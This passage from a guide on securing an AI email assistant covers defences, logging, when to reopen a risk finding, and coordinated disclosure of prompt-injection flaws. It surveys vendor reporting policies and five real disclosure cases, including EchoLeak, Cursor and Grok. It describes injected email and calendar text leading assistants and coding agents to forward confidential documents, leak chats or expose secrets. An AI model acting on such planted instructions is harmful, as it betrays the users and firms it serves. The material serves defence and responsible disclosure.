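| DRIFT on AgentDyn | 56% and 27% | 37.8% and 0.8% |
| Progent on AgentDyn | 56% and 6% | 37.8% and 1.7% |
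| CaMeL on AgentDyn | 56% and 0% | 37.8% and 0% |

In CaMeL's last result, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. This doesn't prove that the design is useless in an office, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly and told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. They also acknowledge that their attacks were relatively weak against the latest models, so the low attack rates may make the defences look more effective than they are. The Progent result on AgentDojo comes from Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company and describe their study as preliminary.

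Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email. They argue that an email assistant's sequence of actions should rarely depend on what outsiders write, so a fixed plan would do little to limit its usefulness. This seems right for "summarise the messages about Project A" but wrong for "deal with whatever these customers are asking for", because the assistant cannot plan that work until it has read the messages. The firm can count how many of its employees' requests are of each kind.

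Later work has reduced the loss of performance for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare many alternative branches in advance, and retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a newer system that completed 36 of 86 comparable tasks (41.9%), compared with 22 (25.6%) for the earlier one. But an attacker can still use a fake button to steer an agent onto a harmful branch of its own plan, so separation limits the attacker's choices but doesn't remove them all.

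A deployer cannot rebuild the assistant this way, but it can ask the vendor whether the part that reads email can also choose actions, and favour a competitor that keeps those two functions separate.

### Logs

Logs can help the firm prevent a repeat of an attack, though not the first one. The rating in the worked example assumed that the firm would notice the first leak, and that assumption is hard to defend without logs.

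David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Failed actions deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early attempts may show up as errors. An attacker who practised on a private copy of the product would leave no such trace. The firm also needs to protect the logs, since a full record of what the assistant read contains a second copy of the firm's confidential mail.

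### What reopens the finding

A finding describes one product, with one configuration, at one time. The firm should reopen it before the review date if any of these events occurs:

- The vendor changes the model. Earlier test results no longer apply, and the assessor needs the new model's system card.
- The vendor or an administrator adds a connector, a tool or a mailbox. This may give outsiders a new way in or data a new way out, so the assessor repeats the exposure questions.
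- Somebody publishes an advisory about the assistant or a similar product. The assessor checks whether the same route exists in the firm's configuration.
- An incident occurs at the firm, or at another customer of the vendor. The firm switches off the affected function first and revises the rating afterwards. A failed attack also counts, because it improves the estimate of how many hostile messages arrive.
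- Employees begin to use the assistant for something new, such as checking suppliers' bank details, which could make a false answer far more expensive.
- The vendor produces new evidence. A good test result should lower the rating as readily as a bad one would raise it.

The assessor usually needs to revise only the affected parts. For example, a new model changes the estimated success rate but not the list of mailboxes the assistant can read.

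A vendor can update a hosted product overnight, so the firm may not hear about some of these changes. Somebody should repeat the check of the five outbound actions every month. The check takes a few minutes and would show whether an update had switched sending back on.

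## Reporting a limitation to the vendor

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant later permits a test on a separate copy of the product, and one of the testers' emails makes the assistant forward a confidential document to an outside address in 7 of 50 attempts. The firm can protect itself the same day by turning off the assistant's ability to send email. But the assessor has become a finder, because she now knows something about the product that the vendor's other customers don't, and that the vendor may not know either.

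### From report to publication

Finders usually wait to publish until the vendor has had time to act, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Two international standards describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor deals with outsiders, such as by receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor checks a report and produces a remedy internally. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law adopts them. The process normally has six stages.

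1. Report: The finder looks for the vendor's reporting policy or security contact, often in a file called security.txt on its website, and sends enough detail for the vendor to repeat the attack.
2. Acknowledgement: The vendor confirms within a few days that it has the report. If it doesn't, the finder can try other contacts, then ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
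3. Triage: The vendor, or a company that handles reports for it, tries to repeat the attack and decides whether it is in scope and how serious it is.
4. Fix or refusal: The vendor changes the product, or explains why it won't.
5. Identifier: An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers assigns one. This is often the vendor itself, but others can do it if the vendor does not.
6. Publication: The vendor publishes an advisory and the finder publishes an account, ideally on the same day.

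The deadlines come from custom. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw private indefinitely by never fixing it.

The assessor's report could be as short as this invented one.

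| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and settings | Version 4.2, opened in a browser, with sending on and approval off. The copy held only invented documents. |
| What happened | An employee account asked for a summary of the day's mail. Text in an outsider's email made the assistant forward a confidential document to an outside address. |
| How often | 7 of 50 attempts on 12 January 2027, each in a new session |
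| What stops it | With approval on, the assistant saved a draft and sent nothing. |
| Evidence | The email and the activity log, in an encrypted file |
| Who else knows | Nobody outside the firm. The vendor should say whether its model supplier needs to know. |
| Publication | On 13 April 2027, 90 days after this report, without the text of the email |

The assessor encrypts the file partly to keep a working attack from spreading. Another reason is that the vendor's support desk may use a language model to sort incoming mail, and the hostile text could mislead it.

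She should check the firm's contract before she promises to publish anything. A vendor that permits a test often requires the firm to keep the results confidential, and a firm that agrees to this without a time limit may not be free to warn anyone. An end date, such as 90 days after the report, is much easier to negotiate before the test than after a bad result.

### What vendors accept reports on

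Whether the vendor takes the report seriously may depend on its reporting policy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on the main bug bounty platforms (which pay finders on vendors' behalf) and through web searches, then checked the vendor's own site.

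The study found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% of all vendors paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 21 vendors offered little more than a contact address.

The researchers sorted the text of the remaining 168 vendors' policies under 15 headings, such as scope, response times and legal protection. Only 48 vendors (18% of the total) mentioned AI flaws. Their policies yielded 422 relevant passages. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 randomly chosen passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them then classified the rest.

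Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | What a finder with an AI flaw would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Nine vendors have detailed rules for AI flaws, 29 just list AI products or types of flaw, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | The vendor accepts reports, but its policy does not mention AI. For 49 of these vendors, the platform that hosts the policy offers AI categories on its form. |
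| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Ninety-six vendors have no channel, and seven refuse AI reports. |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, since only seven of the 264 vendors refuse AI reports. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but only 48 vendors supposedly mention AI. The difference is too small to change the overall findings.

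Model developers were the best prepared. About 48% of them mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors, and only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel. The email assistant's vendor has a reporting policy that doesn't mention prompt injection. If the policy doesn't mention AI at all, it has the same gap as the policies of 44% of vendors.

Policies that did mention AI often named types of flaw, and the study counted how often vendors put each type in or out of scope.

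| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The acceptance figure for prompt injection, 10 out of 14, covers only the vendors that mentioned the attack, at most 14 of the 264. Acceptance is much more consistent when a policy describes a flaw by its result, so a finder should start the report with the result. "An outsider can make the assistant send out a confidential document" describes both access to data and an action without authorisation, whereas "we found a prompt injection" may lead the person doing triage to check a list of excluded attacks. This wording takes no extra effort, but it won't always help, because vendors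 may have had conventional flaws in mind when they listed access to data in their policies.

Piao and colleagues also traced 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025, using archived copies of the policies. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Changes were rare until 2023. The researchers also report that Asana, which makes project management software, accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, but that date is doubtful because the term came into use two years later.

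The study measured reporting policies, not what vendors tell their customers in product documentation. A policy doesn't show how a vendor handles the reports it receives. The policy for Cursor, an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws, yet the company had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code. The sample also favours vendors large enough to appear in Gartner's lists. Smaller vendors have probably done less, as a preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggests.

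### Legal protection for finders

Testing somebody else's system without permission can be a crime, even if the tester means well. Many vendors therefore include a safe harbour in their policies, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI but in only 18% of the others. A finder dealing with a silent vendor will often have no such promise.

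A safe harbour binds only the vendor that wrote it, so the model supplier, the company that owns the servers, or a prosecutor could still take legal action against the researcher. In the United States, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. This policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

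The rules attached to a safe harbour matter as much as the promise. One policy in the study prohibited any action that could harm the vendor's language model systems. A cautious lawyer might read that as a ban on testing prompt injection, even if the vendor only meant to stop people from overloading its servers.

AI testers also risk losing their accounts. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI developers promise good-faith testers protection from suspension as well as from lawsuits. Protection from suspension would matter to a firm whose employees need the same account for their daily work.

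The 400-person firm has written permission for its test, but finders sometimes have none because they never meant to test anything. If an employee notices that a real phishing email has steered the assistant, the assessor can save and report the email and the logs, but should not resend the email through the live product to see how often the attack works.

### Reasons for refusing a report

Piao and colleagues recorded five main reasons that vendors gave for putting AI flaws out of scope. Many of these exclusions concern jailbreaks or false statements, so a reason that is sound for those cases may be weak when applied to the assessor's report.

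Eight vendors required a demonstrable effect on security. This is the best of the reasons, because a vendor that investigated every odd answer would have little time for real attacks. Google excludes jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session, and a person who tricks a chatbot into being rude to them has harmed nobody else. The assessor can meet the requirement with a log showing a confidential document in an outsider's mailbox. The effect of an attack that only distorts a summary would be harder to demonstrate, since the harm comes only when an employee acts on the false information. She could demonstrate it by including the original email, the summary and the payment an employee would have made.

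Seven vendors excluded behaviour that they expected from the model. Language models can be expected to make mistakes, but the vendor sells the email assistant to act for the firm's employees. If the vendor also expects the assistant to act for strangers who write to those employees, it should tell customers so in a limitation disclosure.

Five vendors excluded flaws that a tester could not reproduce, or could not reproduce consistently. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which usually does the same thing each time, but a language model's output varies, so a real attack can fail several times in a row. If the assessor's email works 14% of the time, somebody who tries it three times has a 64% chance of seeing it fail every time. That chance falls to 22% with ten attempts and about 1% with thirty. The assessor should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the successes, and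 ask the vendor to make at least thirty attempts of its own. Even those may all fail if the vendor has changed the model since the test, so the report should also give the model version and the test date.

Two vendors said they could not patch such flaws. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not separate flaws it can fix directly. That is true of prompt injection as a class, and a fair reason not to pay a bounty for every new wording of the attack. But the vendor of the email assistant can still close the route through which the document left, for example by making approval compulsory.

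Four vendors accepted the risk as low, with GitHub describing it as a trade-off between security and usability. A vendor is entitled to make trade-offs in its own product, but much of the loss here would fall on the firm, whose managers can't accept a risk the vendor hasn't told them about.

### Five reports compared

The following five cases show what happened to real reports. They are not a fair sample, since finders are more likely to publicise bad treatment than an uneventful repair.

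| Product | Report and publication | Vendor's response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Reported in January 2025, published in June | Repaired the flaw on its own servers and issued a CVE entry | Fixed |
| Google Gemini (calendar invitations) | Published in January 2026 | Added protections after the report | Fixed |
| Coding agents on GitHub | First reported in October 2025, published in April 2026 | All three companies paid, and none issued a CVE entry | Partly mitigated |
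| Cursor | Reported in December 2025, published in July 2026 | Ruled the report out of scope and stopped replying | Disputed |
| Grok | Reported in June 2026, published in August | Acknowledged the report and gave no date for a fix | Still working |

Of the five, EchoLeak is the closest to the textbook process. A team at Aim Security found the flaw and waited about five months to publish, by which time Microsoft had fixed it. In its CVE entry, Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" and rates it critical, although customers had nothing to install. The Gemini case is less well documented. According to The Next Web, the security company Miggo showed in January 2026 that hidden instructions in calendar invitations could make Gemini act against its user.

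Anthropic, GitHub and Google responded differently to Aonan Guan's reports on their coding agents. Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after confirming that an attacker could steal more access keys, and paid $100. GitHub first called the attack a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* puts Google's payment at $1,337 and reports that GitHub classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation.

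The repairs were narrow. According to Guan, Google added protective instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged, and Anthropic blocked one tool but left the others that a security review doesn't need. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but he has not attempted a full bypass.

EchoLeak got a CVE entry although Microsoft had already protected every customer. Some users of the coding agents needed an entry more, because they had to update their own copies to be safe, but the vulnerabilities in those agents got none.

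The Cursor case is a useful comparison because the flaw was conventional. On Windows, the editor could run a malicious program hidden in a project folder as soon as a developer opened the folder. *Cursor 0day* is the account of the finder, Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and heard nothing until Cursor's head of security explained that an automated process had failed. HackerOne, the platform that handled Cursor's reports, closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard's later requests for updates went unanswered, and it published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first report.

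Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) accepts the blame for the slow communication but defends the exclusion. The company argues that customers choose which projects, prompts and outside content to bring into the editor, so attacks that depend on malicious input generally fall outside its bounty programme. The same reasoning, applied to all AI products, would exclude all indirect prompt injection, because the attack always arrives as input. The argument would be especially weak for the email assistant, since nobody at the firm chooses what strangers send.

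Cursor changed the product anyway. In August it advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later, in which a planted program no longer runs. It may have fixed the problem earlier. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (Cursor, 2026), a customer cited press reports in which the company dated its fix to 13 July, the day before Mindgard published, and complained of having to piece this together from news articles. A member of staff called the criticism of Cursor's communication fair. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prospect of publicity helped bring about the fix.

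Grok, xAI's chatbot, had the worst outcome of the five. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI told xAI on 3 June about an attack that could steal a user's chats, and that xAI acknowledged the report but did not respond further. Reminders in August did not produce a date for a fix, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment. The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

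Adversa went public after about 11 weeks, which is less than 90 days but well over CERT/CC's 45. It had some reason to expect that waiting longer would achieve little. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher whose prompt injection reports xAI closed as "Informational" in 2024. The pattern seems to have continued, as Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reported in November 2026 that the company responded to a different flaw only after the finders tagged Elon Musk on X.

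Adversa also tried its technique on Gemini, where it got past safety rules but could not steal data by the same route. Adversa never formally reported this to Google. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, probably because Google had updated its filters or the model. A vendor can reduce a weakness without outsiders knowing that it did so, or when.

### An attack class in a system built for single flaws

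Some of this confusion comes from using a system designed for a different kind of problem. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) shows what a CVE entry normally covers. It names one vendor, one product, one operating system and version 3.2.16. It classifies the weakness as CWE-426, in which software looks for a program in a place an attacker can control. VulnCheck, a security company authorised to issue CVE numbers, published the entry three days after Mindgard disclosed the flaw publicly. The entry doesn't name a repaired version, but Cursor later supplied one, so customers can tell whether they are safe by checking which version they have.

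Prompt injection is hard to divide into entries like this. Giving every successful wording its own number would create endless entries, and a single entry for the whole weakness in a product would never close, because no version removes it. The CVE programme's rules suggest something in between, since under them flaws that a vendor can fix separately generally get separate numbers. For the email assistant, that would mean one entry for each route the vendor can close, such as forwarding mail without approval or loading images from outside addresses.

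Such an entry covers only the attack route it describes. In August 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak entry, researchers published another attack, which made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox, Ars Technica reported.

The weakness catalogue has had an entry for this class since 2024. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. An assessor can search for related CVE entries by this number, but should also try other terms, because vendors may file the same kind of attack under command injection.

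The title of CWE-1427, like the title of the entry for SQL injection, uses the phrase "improper neutralization", which suggests that a developer left out a step that competent developers take. For SQL injection, that step is the parameterised query. No such step exists for prompt injection, so the label fits every product that feeds outside text to a model, whether its safeguards are strong or missing.

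A weakness may also exist in many products at once. Guan had to make three reports about a single pattern, and he believes it would work on any agent that reads untrusted text and has access to tools and secrets, including email agents. The vendors of those other agents got no report. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5895 covers disclosure that involves several parties, but someone still has to identify them. When the weakness is partly in the underlying model, finders may not know which model a product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors either pass relevant reports to their model supplier or name the supplier and direct finders to its policy.

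### Proposals for wider reporting

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standard reports, legal protection for finders and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that implements part of this proposal. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

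People who found flaws often didn't know that the reporting systems existed or which ones applied to their flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The comparison produced little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is a web form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence. These answers determine which further questions appear. The finder can fill in up to about 30 fields, six of which are compulsory. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download this file without leaving a copy on the server, or have the tool send it to the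 developers, coordinators and incident databases they choose.

The main benefit for the assessor would be reaching the vendor, the model supplier and a coordinator with one report. It might also have saved Mindgard some of the weeks it spent looking for a contact at Cursor. But most of the trouble in the five cases came after the vendor received the report, and a better form can't make a vendor repair a flaw or publish an advisory. Sending a copy to a coordinator might help, because the vendor would know that someone else was tracking the dates.

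Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that collecting details of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, although the tool doesn't store reports centrally.

### Whether every injection needs a report

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong model for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one prompt protects nobody for long, because researchers will often find another the same day, and that calling the first one "fixed" gives customers a false sense of safety. He would treat injections like malware, which defenders share publicly as soon as they find it, without asking Microsoft or Apple to repair an operating system each time. Bargury has a commercial interest in the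 subject because he co-founded a company that secures AI agents, but the narrow repairs to the coding agents support his point.

The comparison with malware does not extend to what defenders would share. As Bargury himself notes, they usually publish a malicious file's hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file but not recreate it. Prompt injection has no equivalent, because a hash of the text would stop matching as soon as an attacker changed a word, and publishing the text itself would give anyone a working attack. Criminals also already use most of the malware that defenders share, while an attack that a firm's testers have just written may be known to nobody else.

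Bargury does allow for private disclosure of problems in how a vendor has built its agent, because vendors can make risky design choices without realising it. To apply this, the assessor can ask whether one change to the product would stop the attack, however it was worded. Forwarding without approval passes this test because the vendor can make approval compulsory. Until it does, publishing the details would endanger its other customers, so a private report and a 90-day wait make sense.

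Suppose the testers had also found an email that makes the assistant give a false summary. The vendor can train the model or adjust its detector, but probably no single change would stop every version of that attack. The assessor should still send the vendor the example, which may help improve both the model and the detector. She has little reason to wait 90 days before telling other customers that incoming mail can distort the assistant's summaries, as long as she doesn't share the email's wording with them and her contract allows it. Once they know, those customers can start checking payment details against the original email.
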